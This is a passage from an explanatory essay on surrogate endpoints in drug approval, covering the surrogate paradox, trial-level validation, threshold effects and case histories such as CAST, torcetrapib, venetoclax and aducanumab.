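The drug improves the surrogate but increases mortality. It raises the share of patients with the good value from 30 to 80 percent, and in both arms those patients die at half the rate of the others. If mortality at each surrogate value had stayed as it was in the control arm, overall mortality would have fallen from 6.8 to 4.8 percent, or 20 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. But treated patients die at twice the rate of control patients with the same surrogate value, so the drug causes 28 extra deaths per 1,000.

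*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together rule out the paradox. In each arm, patients with better surrogate values must tend to have better outcomes. The treatment must improve the surrogate across its whole range. At every surrogate value, treated patients must do at least as well as control patients. The made-up trial meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Checking the third requires outcome data from treated patients, which a trial that relies on the surrogate does not collect.

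A drug can fail these conditions without being harmful overall. If the drug raised mortality at each surrogate value by 30 percent instead of 100 percent, overall mortality would be 6.2 percent, still lower than in the control arm. The harm would outweigh the benefit of the improved surrogate only if mortality at each value rose by more than about 42 percent.

Mortality at the same surrogate value can be higher in the drug arm even if the drug is not toxic. Suppose that in the control arm, 30 of every 100 patients have the good value and a 4 percent risk of death, while the other 70 have an 8 percent risk. The drug gives the good value to 50 more patients in every 100 but leaves their risk at 8 percent. Mortality among patients with the good value is then 6.5 percent in the drug arm, compared with 4 percent in the control arm, but overall mortality is 6.8 percent in both. The marker still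 appears to predict survival in the drug arm because patients with the good value have lower mortality than the rest.

The paradox can occur even when a drug affects the outcome only through the surrogate. For example, raising a marker might lower the risk of death by 2 percentage points in nine patients out of ten and increase it by 5 points in the tenth. Raising the marker in everyone would then save lives on average. But a drug that raised it only in the patients harmed by the increase would improve the marker on average and increase deaths by half a percentage point. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) shows that for this reason a positive average effect of the surrogate on the outcome is not enough to exclude the paradox, and that the effect has to be larger than a certain threshold.

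### Comparing treatment effects across trials

A single trial can rarely settle these questions, so statisticians now usually analyze many randomized trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. They test whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome, a relationship called the trial-level association.

For each trial i, they first estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, α, and its effect on the outcome, β. They then fit a straight line through the results, with each trial as one point:

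βᵢ = a + b × αᵢ + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that the line explains. It ranges from 0, where knowing the effect on the surrogate doesn't help predict the effect on the outcome, to 1, where the prediction is exact. Randomization protects each trial's two estimates from the differences between patients that distort an ordinary correlation. The method doesn't show that the surrogate causes the outcome, but a regulator mainly needs the prediction to be right.

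For pCR and event-free survival, the trial-level R² was 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.25. Critics objected that 12 trials were too few, that the treatments varied widely and that the analysis mixed several subtypes of breast cancer. Some argued for accepting pCR because it was strongly associated with survival among patients. Buyse and colleagues reject that argument, even if the pooled analysis was flawed, because an association among patients cannot show whether a treatment's effect on pCR predicts its effect on event-free survival. According to Weir and Taylor, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on which treatments the health service should pay for, also says that patient-level association alone is insufficient.

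The FDA nonetheless accepts pCR as a basis for accelerated approval, which does not require a strong trial-level association.

Disease-free survival (the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies) has a much better record in early HER2-positive breast cancer, in which the tumor makes too much of a growth-promoting protein. Across eight trials of drugs against HER2, with 21,480 patients, its trial-level R² with overall survival was 0.85 (interval 0.67 to 1.00). That figure excludes one outlying trial. Using disease-free survival also saves years, because the cancer had returned or the patient had died in 20 percent of cases after about 6 years, while it took about 13 years for 20 percent of patients to die.

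Such results are less common in advanced cancer, where the FDA relies most on surrogates. Buyse and colleagues report that response rate and PFS have failed as surrogates for overall survival in most of the solid tumors studied with individual patient data. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming describe only a modest correlation between effects on PFS and on survival in trials of checkpoint inhibitors, a widely used immunotherapy.

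Researchers have not agreed on an R² above which a surrogate counts as valid. Germany's health technology institute uses fixed cutoffs, but Weir and Taylor argue that the context should matter too. Estimates of R² are also often imprecise, because a disease may have only ten or twenty suitable trials, and adding or removing one can change the estimate a great deal.

### The surrogate threshold effect

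R² describes a surrogate's overall record, but a regulator looking at one drug needs to know whether that drug's effect on the surrogate is large enough to predict a benefit on the outcome. In 2006, Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts such a benefit with reasonable confidence.

Suppose, as a toy case, that past trials of drugs for some cancer give the following line, where g is the gain in median PFS in months:

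predicted gain in median survival = 0.4g − 0.5

Suppose also that the prediction limits are 0.7 months on either side. These limits show where the true effect in a new trial is likely to fall, given the scatter of past trials around the line. A drug that delays progression by 2 months then has a predicted survival gain of 0.3 months, with a range from a loss of 0.4 months to a gain of 1.0, so it could shorten survival.

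For the whole range to lie above zero, the lower limit must be positive:

0.4g − 0.5 − 0.7 > 0, so g > 3

The threshold is therefore a PFS gain of 3 months. The predicted survival gain becomes positive at 1.25 months, so a company that looked only at the line would claim success for drugs with less than half the necessary effect. The line's constant is negative, so a drug that does not delay progression is predicted to shorten survival by about half a month, as one might expect if these drugs have serious side effects.

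In a real analysis, the limits widen for effects far from those in earlier trials, and are wide everywhere if there are few trials. With more trials, we could estimate the line better, but real differences between drugs would remain. If the limits in the toy case were 2 months on either side, the threshold would be 6.25 months. Even a surrogate that correlates well with survival is of little use if no drug is likely to reach its threshold.

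### Why validation may not carry over to a new drug

The line from past trials describes the drugs and patients in those trials. Researchers who use it for a new drug assume that the drug's other effects will be about as good or bad as those of the older drugs. That assumption may be wrong for a drug with a new mechanism. If the new drug were more toxic, so that the constant in the toy case was −1.5 instead of −0.5, the true threshold would be 5.5 months. Researchers couldn't learn this from the older trials, so they would still use a threshold of 3 months.

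A surrogate may also predict the outcome less well as medical care changes. In advanced colorectal cancer, the trial-level R² between progression-free survival and overall survival was 0.98 (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.00) in 10 trials from a period when patients whose cancer had grown could get only treatments based on fluorouracil, an old chemotherapy drug. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it was 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68). The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the relationship weakened as patients gained more effective treatments to use after their cancer had grown.

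For these reasons, the FDA's case-by-case approach to surrogates is sensible, but the agency has the least evidence where surrogates are most attractive. For the first drug of a new class, there are no earlier trials to draw on, and for a rare disease there may never be enough trials to estimate how well a drug's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Validation mostly helps later drugs in a class, and only if companies keep measuring survival for the early ones.

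### The surrogate index

When one marker misses part of a drug's effect, researchers can measure several. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed the surrogate index, a method for combining them. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) describes this method.

Researchers begin with existing records that include patients' characteristics (X), short-term measurements (S) and long-term outcomes (Y). From these they build a model that predicts the outcome:

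h(x, s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s]

In the new trial, researchers record only the patients' characteristics and short-term measurements. They use the model to predict each patient's outcome, then estimate the treatment effect as the difference between the average predictions in the two arms.

The estimate is correct if three assumptions hold. First, among patients with the same characteristics, receiving the treatment must be unrelated to how they would otherwise have fared, which randomization ensures within a trial. Second, the measurements and characteristics together must account for the treatment's entire effect on the outcome, which is Prentice's central condition. Third, the relationship between the measurements and the outcome must be the same in the old records as in the trial, which is called comparability.

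The second assumption fails in the made-up trial in the table. A model built from records of untreated patients would predict 4 percent mortality for those with the good value and 8 percent for the rest. For the treated arm, it would predict overall mortality of 4.8 percent, half the true figure. More measurements would help only if at least one picked up the drug's harm. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, similarly argue that AI models can predict heart failure accurately from electrocardiograms and still miss how a treatment works.

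Margueritte and colleagues also see a practical obstacle. The index depends partly on patients' characteristics before treatment, such as age. Regulators generally do not accept these as part of a trial endpoint, because a company also uses them to select patients and could manipulate the result. Margueritte and colleagues propose a formula, fixed before the trial begins, that uses only measurements taken after treatment.

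They also warn against choosing a formula just because it reproduces a drug's average effect. If a drug raises a marker by 10 units and lowers mortality by 2 percentage points, multiplying the change in the marker by 0.2 gives exactly the reduction in mortality. A multiplier like this can be found for any marker the drug affects, even an irrelevant one. Their method instead selects a formula that matches the treatment's effect separately in different kinds of patients, which is much less likely to happen by chance. In simulations and in data from one real experiment, it predicted treatment effects better than established methods did. It still assumes that the drug has no effect on the outcome beyond what the measurements capture.

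### Measuring resilience to the paradox

In recent work, statisticians expect a new trial to differ from earlier ones and examine how large the difference would have to be to reverse the conclusion. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) considers a single earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, followed by a new study that measured only the surrogate.

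The researchers use the earlier study to estimate two curves, one for each arm, that give the average outcome at every surrogate value. They then generate hundreds of altered versions of these curves, each bent away from the original by a random but limited amount. For each version, they insert the surrogate values from the new study and calculate the treatment's effect on the outcome. The share of versions in which the treatment does harm is called the "resilience probability". It estimates the chance of the paradox, so a low value is reassuring, despite the name.

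They tested the method on two trials that compared three-drug with two-drug HIV treatment. The surrogate was the change in CD4 cell count over 24 weeks, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. The estimated chance of the paradox was 1.4 percent, with a standard error of about the same size. In 90 percent of the simulations, the benefit exceeded 0.41 on the study's outcome scale, a value they call the resilience bound.

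These results depend on how far the researchers allow the curves to bend. When they allowed much more bending, the bound became negative, so they could no longer rule out harm with the same confidence. They can work out how much the curves could bend without changing the conclusion, but they can't tell from one earlier study how much bending is realistic.

*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) addresses this by estimating from several earlier studies how much the curves usually vary. In simulations with flexible curves, the estimates were close to the truth. When the curves were forced to be straight lines, the method could fail badly, and in one scenario it estimated the chance of the paradox at 84 percent when the true figure was 8 percent.

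Hsiao and Parast tested their method on real data from a trial comparing two schizophrenia drugs, risperidone and haloperidol. They treated the patients of each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate study, and used an 18-item symptom questionnaire as a surrogate for a 30-item one. They then set aside two psychiatrists. One psychiatrist's patients showed the paradox, with risperidone looking better on the short questionnaire and worse on the long one, while the other's did not. Using the remaining 26 studies, the method estimated the chance of the paradox at 15 percent for the first and 2 percent for the second. Hsiao and Parast take this as evidence that the method can distinguish such cases. But the standard errors were 35 and 31 percentage points, so 26 small studies were not enough to separate the two cases clearly.

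A trial shows how some patients do with a drug and how others do without it, but not how the same patient would have done both ways. The data therefore can't settle which patients the drug helped, or whether they were the ones whose surrogate improved. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider a range of answers they find plausible and score a surrogate by how much of the variation in individual benefit it explains under the least favorable one. The score shrinks toward zero if the data can't rule out that the surrogate and the outcome moved in opposite directions.

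Because the method is cautious, it may reject useful surrogates. Liu and colleagues give an example from kidney disease, using the change in kidney function after 18 months as a surrogate for the change after two years. Like the short questionnaire and the CD4 count, that surrogate is close to the outcome it replaces, and researchers could measure both within a couple of years. Predicting survival from tumor shrinkage is much harder, and none of the three examples covers it.

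## How have surrogates fared when outcomes were measured?

Researchers have sometimes run long trials to measure outcomes even though doctors already trusted the surrogate. Some of those trials confirmed that the drugs saved lives, and others found that the drugs were killing patients. The best-known failure of a surrogate came in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which the FDA cited in 1992 when it acknowledged that its judgments about surrogates could be wrong.

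### Drugs for irregular heartbeats

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, in which a lower chamber contracts before it has filled. Survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die, even after researchers allowed for how well their hearts pumped. Extra beats can also turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that quickly kills. Many cardiologists concluded that suppressing the extra beats would prevent sudden deaths.

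*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's history of how the FDA came to accept suppression of extra heartbeats as an endpoint for drug approval. The cardiologist Bernard Lown, who promoted the theory that extra beats lead to sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed drugs to suppress them. The FDA and drug companies held a conference to decide whether approval trials should count deaths or extra beats. By Holman's account, the cardiologist who led the expert panel had industry support and prevented critics from debating the theory. The FDA chose extra beats, although several of its own staff acknowledged that suppressing them did not guarantee a benefit.

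Flecainide came to market in 1986 and encainide in 1987. The FDA had approved them for life-threatening irregular heart rhythms and for some milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also prescribed them for extra beats that patients did not notice. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two, according to manufacturers' estimates cited in Maloney's (1989) editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

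The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored CAST to find out whether the drugs prevented deaths. The trial enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. The investigators first gave each patient flecainide, encainide or a third drug, moricizine, and checked a heart recording to see whether it worked. By March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and only those patients were then randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo. This made the trial a favorable test of the theory, since every randomized patient had already shown the desired effect on the surrogate.

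In April 1989, the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients on flecainide or encainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The institute stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent) had died after an average of ten months. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

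| Cause of death | Flecainide or encainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular rhythms, but those deaths more than doubled. The two groups had similar rates of fainting, new heart attacks and nonfatal rhythm problems, so doctors had little warning. When a patient on one of these drugs died suddenly, the earlier heart attack was an obvious explanation. Only a comparison with similar patients on placebo could reveal the excess deaths. The investigators never established how the drugs caused them.

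The trial continued with moricizine, which had shown no clear harm by 1989. The investigators stopped this second trial early too, because patients died more often in their first 14 days on the drug, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). Over the longer term, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of an irregular rhythm, a difference that chance could easily explain. Beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, did help heart attack survivors live longer, and Maloney noted that this benefit seemed unrelated to suppressing extra beats. Doctors who judged drugs by how well they suppressed extra beats would therefore have undervalued beta blockers.

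Nobody knows how many people the drugs killed outside the trial. If all 200,000 users had faced the same added risk as the patients in CAST, there would have been more than 11,000 extra deaths a year, but many users had not had a recent heart attack and were probably at lower risk. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, found no such excess in national death rates from coronary disease and concluded that the data ruled out 6,000 or more extra deaths a year. Their method could have missed part of the effect, because they fitted the expected trend to the same years people were taking the drugs. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied CAST's result too broadly, to patients with other heart conditions whom the trial never studied.

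### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. Its outcome trial enrolled 15,067 people with heart disease or diabetes. All took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen 72 percent and LDL had fallen 25 percent.

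The investigators planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years, but stopped the trial on the safety board's advice after a median follow-up of 550 days. By then, 6.2 percent of patients on torcetrapib and 5.0 percent of the others had had a heart attack, stroke or other major cardiovascular event, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010). Deaths from any cause occurred in 1.2 percent of patients on torcetrapib and 0.8 percent of the others (hazard ratio 1.58, 95 percent confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19).

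Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points, but this may not explain the deaths. Patients whose blood pressure rose by more than 2.5 points died less often than the rest (0.9 percent against 1.5 percent). Deaths were more common among patients whose potassium had fallen further, which suggests a different cause. Torcetrapib increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium. The investigators could not settle the cause because they made these comparisons after the trial and did not randomize patients by potassium or blood pressure.

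A later trial of anacetrapib, which blocks the same protein, suggests that the problem was specific to torcetrapib and not shared by its whole class. Anacetrapib roughly doubled HDL and reduced major coronary events, with no significant effect on deaths. But it also lowered the harmful forms of cholesterol, which could account for the benefit, so the trial does not show that HDL is a reliable surrogate.

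Torcetrapib also raises doubts about LDL, which the FDA accepts as grounds for traditional approval. The drug cut LDL by a quarter but still increased deaths. Reviewers would have seen that it raised blood pressure, but they could not have calculated from that or the cholesterol results that it would do more harm than good. Because the company ran the outcome trial before approval, the drug did not reach hundreds of thousands of patients first, as flecainide and encainide had.

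### Venetoclax in multiple myeloma

The BELLINI trial tested venetoclax, which the FDA had already approved for other blood cancers, in 291 patients whose multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, had returned or resisted treatment. All the patients received two standard drugs. Two thirds also received venetoclax and the rest a placebo. In March 2019 the FDA (2019) halted enrollment and published its analysis of the interim data:

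| | Venetoclax | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Median progression-free survival | 22.4 months | 11.5 months |
| Response rate | 82% | 68% |
| No cancer cells found by a highly sensitive test | 13.4% | 1.0% |
| Deaths | 41 of 194 (21.1%) | 11 of 97 (11.3%) |

Three surrogates favored venetoclax, but the hazard ratio for death was 2.03 (confidence interval 1.04 to 3.94). Progression-free survival counts deaths as well as progressions, but venetoclax delayed so many progressions that this measure nearly doubled despite the extra deaths.

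Infections accounted for much of the difference. Serious infections were about equally common in the two groups, at 28 and 27 percent, but eight patients on venetoclax and none on placebo died of an infection, according to The ASCO Post's *Addition of Venetoclax to Bortezomib/Dexamethasone in Relapsed or Refractory Multiple Myeloma*. Most deaths during treatment came within its first six months.

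The gap in deaths narrowed with time. Kumar, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Venetoclax or placebo in combination with bortezomib and dexamethasone*, report a final hazard ratio for death of 1.19 after a median follow-up of almost four years, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.77. The trial shows more deaths early on with venetoclax, but the interval is too wide to prove that the drug shortens survival overall. Nor is there any sign of the longer life that an extra year without progression would lead a patient to expect. Kumar and colleagues conclude that doctors should avoid the drug in the general population of such patients.

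Venetoclax may still help some myeloma patients. In BELLINI, the hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.21 among patients whose cancer had a particular genetic change or made large amounts of the protein that venetoclax blocks. Some people also support using the sensitive test for remaining cancer cells as a surrogate, and in 2024 the FDA asked an advisory committee to consider it for myeloma trials. BELLINI shows that a drug can improve the test result without improving survival, but a single trial cannot show how well the test predicts survival across drugs.

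### HIV viral load

Several large trials of HIV drugs gave researchers an early chance to compare a surrogate with deaths. In *A Controlled Trial of Two Nucleoside Analogues plus Indinavir*, Hammer, Squires and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 1,156 patients with advanced infection to two older drugs alone or to the same drugs plus indinavir, one of the new protease inhibitors. Of the patients on two drugs, 11 percent developed AIDS or died, compared with 6 percent of those on three, a hazard ratio of 0.50. Death rates were 3.1 percent on two drugs and 1.4 percent on three. Improvements in viral load and CD4 counts paralleled these outcomes.

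In July 1997 the FDA asked its advisers whether viral load could support traditional approval. Researchers from companies, universities and government had pooled trials with more than 5,000 patients. FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements* (2002) recounts that patients whose viral load fell more after starting treatment were less likely to get sicker or die. This held at high and low CD4 counts, with and without earlier HIV treatment, and for different drug combinations. The advisers agreed to the change. Since then, the FDA has accepted a fall in viral load over 24 weeks as grounds for accelerated approval and lasting suppression over at least 48 weeks as grounds for traditional approval.

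The link between viral load and clinical outcomes was strong but imperfect. Across 16 randomized trials of older HIV drugs, a tenfold fall in viral load at 24 weeks was associated with a 51 percent lower hazard of AIDS or death. But treatment comparisons with similar changes in viral load and CD4 count could differ in outcomes. The FDA's advisers wanted CD4 counts to agree with the viral load results, and the agency continued to check safety separately. Companies typically supplied data on at least 400 to 500 patients treated for about six months, which gives a reasonable chance of finding a side effect that affects one patient in a hundred.

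Even so, slides published by the Forum for Collaborative HIV Research describe viral load as the most rigorously confirmed surrogate in drug development. One reason for its success is that the virus destroys the immune system, so a drug that stops it from multiplying acts on the cause of the disease, whereas the extra beats in CAST may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart. HIV treatment also had large effects. A treatment that halves the rate of AIDS and death can have some serious side effects and still leave patients much better off.

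By 2002, combination treatment was working so well that too few patients were becoming ill to make new outcome trials practical for every HIV drug. The FDA could stop requiring these trials because it had insisted on them for the earlier drugs.

### Blood pressure and LDL cholesterol

Blood pressure and LDL became accepted surrogates through outcome trials of drugs that work in different ways. Diuretics make the kidneys shed salt and water, while calcium channel blockers relax the arteries, and both prevent strokes. Trials of diuretics alone could not have ruled out that some other effect of the drugs prevented the strokes. When drugs with little in common except that they lower blood pressure all prevent strokes, the fall in blood pressure is the most likely reason.

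The same reasoning supports LDL as a surrogate. Statins reduce the liver's production of cholesterol, ezetimibe blocks its absorption from the gut, and the newer PCSK9 inhibitors help the liver clear LDL from the blood. In large trials, each of these treatments reduced heart attacks. Much of this evidence came after the FDA had begun approving drugs based on their effect on LDL. Results from the main statin trials were not yet available in 1992. The early approvals were therefore risky, but later trials supported them.

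Heart attacks and strokes are also common enough that companies and governments could enroll thousands of people per trial and measure the benefit precisely. After many such trials, a regulator can estimate fairly well how much benefit to expect from a given fall in blood pressure or LDL, and can notice when a drug departs from the pattern. A new drug can still carry a danger of its own, as torcetrapib did.

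### The record in cancer

Cancer surrogates have a much weaker record. *Confirming Hope*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, cites a review of 15 validation studies that the FDA conducted for cancer drugs. Only one found a strong correlation between the surrogate and overall survival, which fits the poor results that Buyse and colleagues reported for response rate and progression-free survival.

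How well PFS predicts survival varies around the average from one cancer to another. The Institute for Progress calls PFS highly predictive of survival in advanced colorectal cancer. But the correlation there was much weaker in later trials. In breast cancer, the Institute finds that PFS has little validity. The FDA used PFS data to approve bevacizumab for breast cancer and later withdrew that approval.

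Counting approved drugs is a rougher way to judge surrogates. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* (Jamal, Sahvan and colleagues, 2025) examined the 67 trials behind approvals for cancers of the digestive system between 2006 and January 2025. The main endpoint was a surrogate in 28 of them. Eleven of those 28 trials showed longer survival, and the improvement was statistically significant in seven.

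Seven of 28 makes the result look worse than it is, because 12 of the 67 trials had a single arm. Those 12 almost certainly relied on surrogates and could not have shown a survival gain. That leaves about 16 trials that could have shown one, and seven of them did. Some of the other nine may have been too small to detect a real improvement.

A drug that delays tumor growth could be worth taking even if it does not lengthen life, provided patients feel better for longer. Quality of life improved in only five of the 21 surrogate-based trials that measured it. The share was not much higher among trials that measured survival, at 12 of 39. The median survival gain in those trials was also small, at 2.1 months, so choosing a clinical endpoint does not guarantee a large benefit.

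PFS can also mislead because of how researchers measure it. When a patient leaves a trial before the cancer has grown, researchers censor that patient, meaning they count only the time up to that point. This can bias the result if the patients who leave differ from those who stay. If sicker patients leave the drug group because of side effects, for example, the drug looks better than it is. Jamal and colleagues suggest this as one reason everolimus improved PFS but not survival in three trials in neuroendocrine tumors, which arise in hormone-producing cells. Researchers censored 35 percent of patients on everolimus and 20 percent of the control group.

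### Validation of the FDA's listed surrogates

Many surrogates used outside cancer also lack strong evidence. The FDA's public table lists more than 200 surrogates. Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for other chronic diseases. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis (a study that pools results from several trials) linking treatment effects on the surrogate to effects on patients. Only three of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations.

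A surrogate without a published meta-analysis may still be sound. FDA officials once said that the agency usually required at least evidence from meta-analyses before it used a surrogate for traditional approval. According to the Federation of American Scientists, officials have more recently described a wider range of evidence, including biological mechanisms, population studies and the agency's own analyses of trial data. Companies submit detailed patient records to the FDA that outside researchers rarely see, so the agency may have evidence that isn't in the published literature.

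But the FDA does not publish this evidence alongside the table, and drug developers treat a listing as a sign that the agency will accept the surrogate again. Developers also have little reason to test the surrogate. A company that has used one to win approval gains nothing from a study showing that it does not predict survival, and a study that supports the surrogate benefits competitors just as much as the company. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants public agencies to pay for validation and the FDA to drop surrogates that fail.

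### Whether crossover hides survival gains

Defenders of progression-free survival (PFS) reasonably argue that its weak correlations with overall survival may partly reflect trial design. Many cancer trials let patients in the control group switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, which is called crossover. Such a trial compares taking the drug early with taking it late, and may find no difference in survival even if the drug lengthens life.

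Suppose that patients on the older treatment live 6 months before their cancer grows and 12 months afterward, or 18 in all. A new drug delays growth by 3 months and changes nothing else, so patients who take it live 21 months. If control patients switch to the drug when their cancer grows and gain the same 3 months, they also live 21 months. The trial then shows no difference in survival, even though the drug adds 3 months of life for everyone who takes it.

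Treatments given after progression can obscure a survival gain even without crossover. In the example, PFS rises from 6 months to 9, a hazard ratio of about 0.67, which researchers can detect with roughly 190 events. Survival rises from 18 months to 21, a ratio of about 0.86, which takes about 1,300 deaths to detect. If better later treatments doubled survival after progression from 12 months to 24, detecting the same 3-month gain would take about 3,450 deaths. Few cancer trials are that large, so many would miss the gain.

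In colorectal cancer, the correlation weakened as treatment options grew, which fits this account. In cancers where people live for years after progression, the lack of a survival difference in a trial is weak evidence that the drug does not work.

Crossover is a poor explanation for the BELLINI result, though. If control patients switch to a helpful drug, survival in the two groups should become more similar, but in BELLINI more people died in the group that took the drug first. Crossover also explains little in patients who have already had two or more treatments. Few effective drugs remain for them and many die soon, so a survival gain should be easier to see. Yet the FDA has relied on response rate most in this group.

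The argument also fails to distinguish two situations. If control patients catch up because they later receive the new drug, the drug may well lengthen life, and the trial shows only that they can safely wait for it. If they catch up by taking other available drugs, adding the new one does not lengthen life under current care. In that case there was no survival gain for the trial to hide, and the PFS result wrongly predicted one.

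Crossover and later treatments therefore probably explain part of the weak correlation, mostly in cancers where patients live long after progression. But their presence in a trial does not prove that the drug has a survival benefit the trial missed, because a useless drug would also show no survival difference. Statisticians can try to estimate how long control patients would have lived without switching to the drug, but a common method assumes that the drug works as well after progression as before it, and this is hard to check in a trial where many control patients switched.

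## What happened with aducanumab?

Outcome data usually come after an accelerated approval, but for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen, they came before it. Two large trials had measured how fast patients declined, and their results conflicted on whether the drug helped. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid from the brain.

### The amyloid hypothesis

Two kinds of protein deposit build up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease: plaques of beta-amyloid between nerve cells and tangles of a protein called tau inside them. According to the amyloid hypothesis, amyloid accumulates first and triggers the tau damage that kills nerve cells. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024) cites genetic evidence for this hypothesis. Some families inherit Alzheimer's through mutations in the protein from which amyloid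 forms, or in the enzyme that cuts amyloid from that protein, and these mutations lead to too much amyloid.

If the amyloid hypothesis is right, amyloid is on the causal path to dementia. But amyloid builds up for decades and levels off before most symptoms appear. Tau tracks symptoms more closely. Some older people have plenty of amyloid and no memory problems. By the time a patient sees a doctor, the disease may no longer depend on the amyloid that started it.

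Several early antibodies against amyloid failed to slow Alzheimer's disease, but they removed very little plaque, so their failure didn't show what would happen if a drug removed most of it. Aducanumab removed most of it. In a first trial with fewer than 200 patients, a year on the highest dose brought amyloid close to the level at which a brain scan counts as negative. Those patients also seemed to decline more slowly, which persuaded Biogen to run two much larger trials.

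### Two identical trials with different results

The trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, began in 2015 with the same design. They enrolled people aged 50 to 85 who had amyloid on a brain scan and either mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. Researchers randomly assigned a third of them to placebo, a third to a low dose and a third to a high dose, all given by infusion every four weeks.

The main endpoint was the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB). A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas, such as memory, judgment and personal care. Each area scores 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3, so the total runs from 0 to 18, and higher scores are worse. Biogen expected patients on placebo to worsen by about 2 points over 78 weeks and designed the trials to detect a half-point reduction in that decline.

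In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials for futility, meaning that they looked very unlikely to succeed. Statisticians had used data from about half the patients to estimate the chance that each dose would show a significant benefit by the end. The rule was to stop if that chance was below 20 percent for every dose in both trials. They pooled the two trials to project the remaining results, assuming the drug would work about equally well in each.

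That assumption turned out to be wrong. Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease*, report that separate projections would have given the high dose a 59 percent chance of success in EMERGE and no chance in ENGAGE. Under the same rule, the trials would have continued. Biogen then analyzed all the data collected up to the day before the announcement, which included 65 percent more observations. For the high dose compared with placebo, the results were:

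| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the trial, all groups | 1,638 | 1,647 |
| Difference in CDR-SB at 78 weeks | −0.39 | +0.03 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | −0.69 to −0.09 | −0.26 to 0.33 |
| Decline relative to placebo | 22% less | 2% more |
| Difference in amyloid signal on scans | −0.278 | −0.232 |
| High-dose patients whose scans fell to a proposed "negative" level | 48% | 31% |

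In EMERGE, the high-dose group also did better than the placebo group on three other scales of memory and daily function. The low dose had no significant effect in either trial.

The two trials had identical designs, so it is reasonable to average their results. Weighting each trial by its precision gives a high-dose benefit of 0.18 points, with a confidence interval from a benefit of 0.39 to a harm of 0.03. The drug may therefore have had a small effect or none.

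Biogen argued that ENGAGE was a less fair test of the drug. About two thirds of the patients carried ApoE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's and of brain swelling from these antibodies. Biogen at first set the target dose for carriers in the high-dose group at 6 milligrams per kilogram, then raised it to 10 partway through. ENGAGE had enrolled about 200 more patients than EMERGE by then, so fewer of its patients got the full dose for long. A few patients in ENGAGE's high-dose group also declined unusually fast.

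Some evidence supports the dose explanation. ENGAGE patients who received at least 14 full doses did about as well as similar patients in EMERGE, according to *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease*. But nobody randomized patients to complete 14 doses, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. FDA statisticians found other problems with the explanation. Among patients who joined EMERGE after the dose change, the low dose did better than the high dose. Patients without the gene variant had the high dose as their target from the beginning, yet they generally benefited less than carriers.

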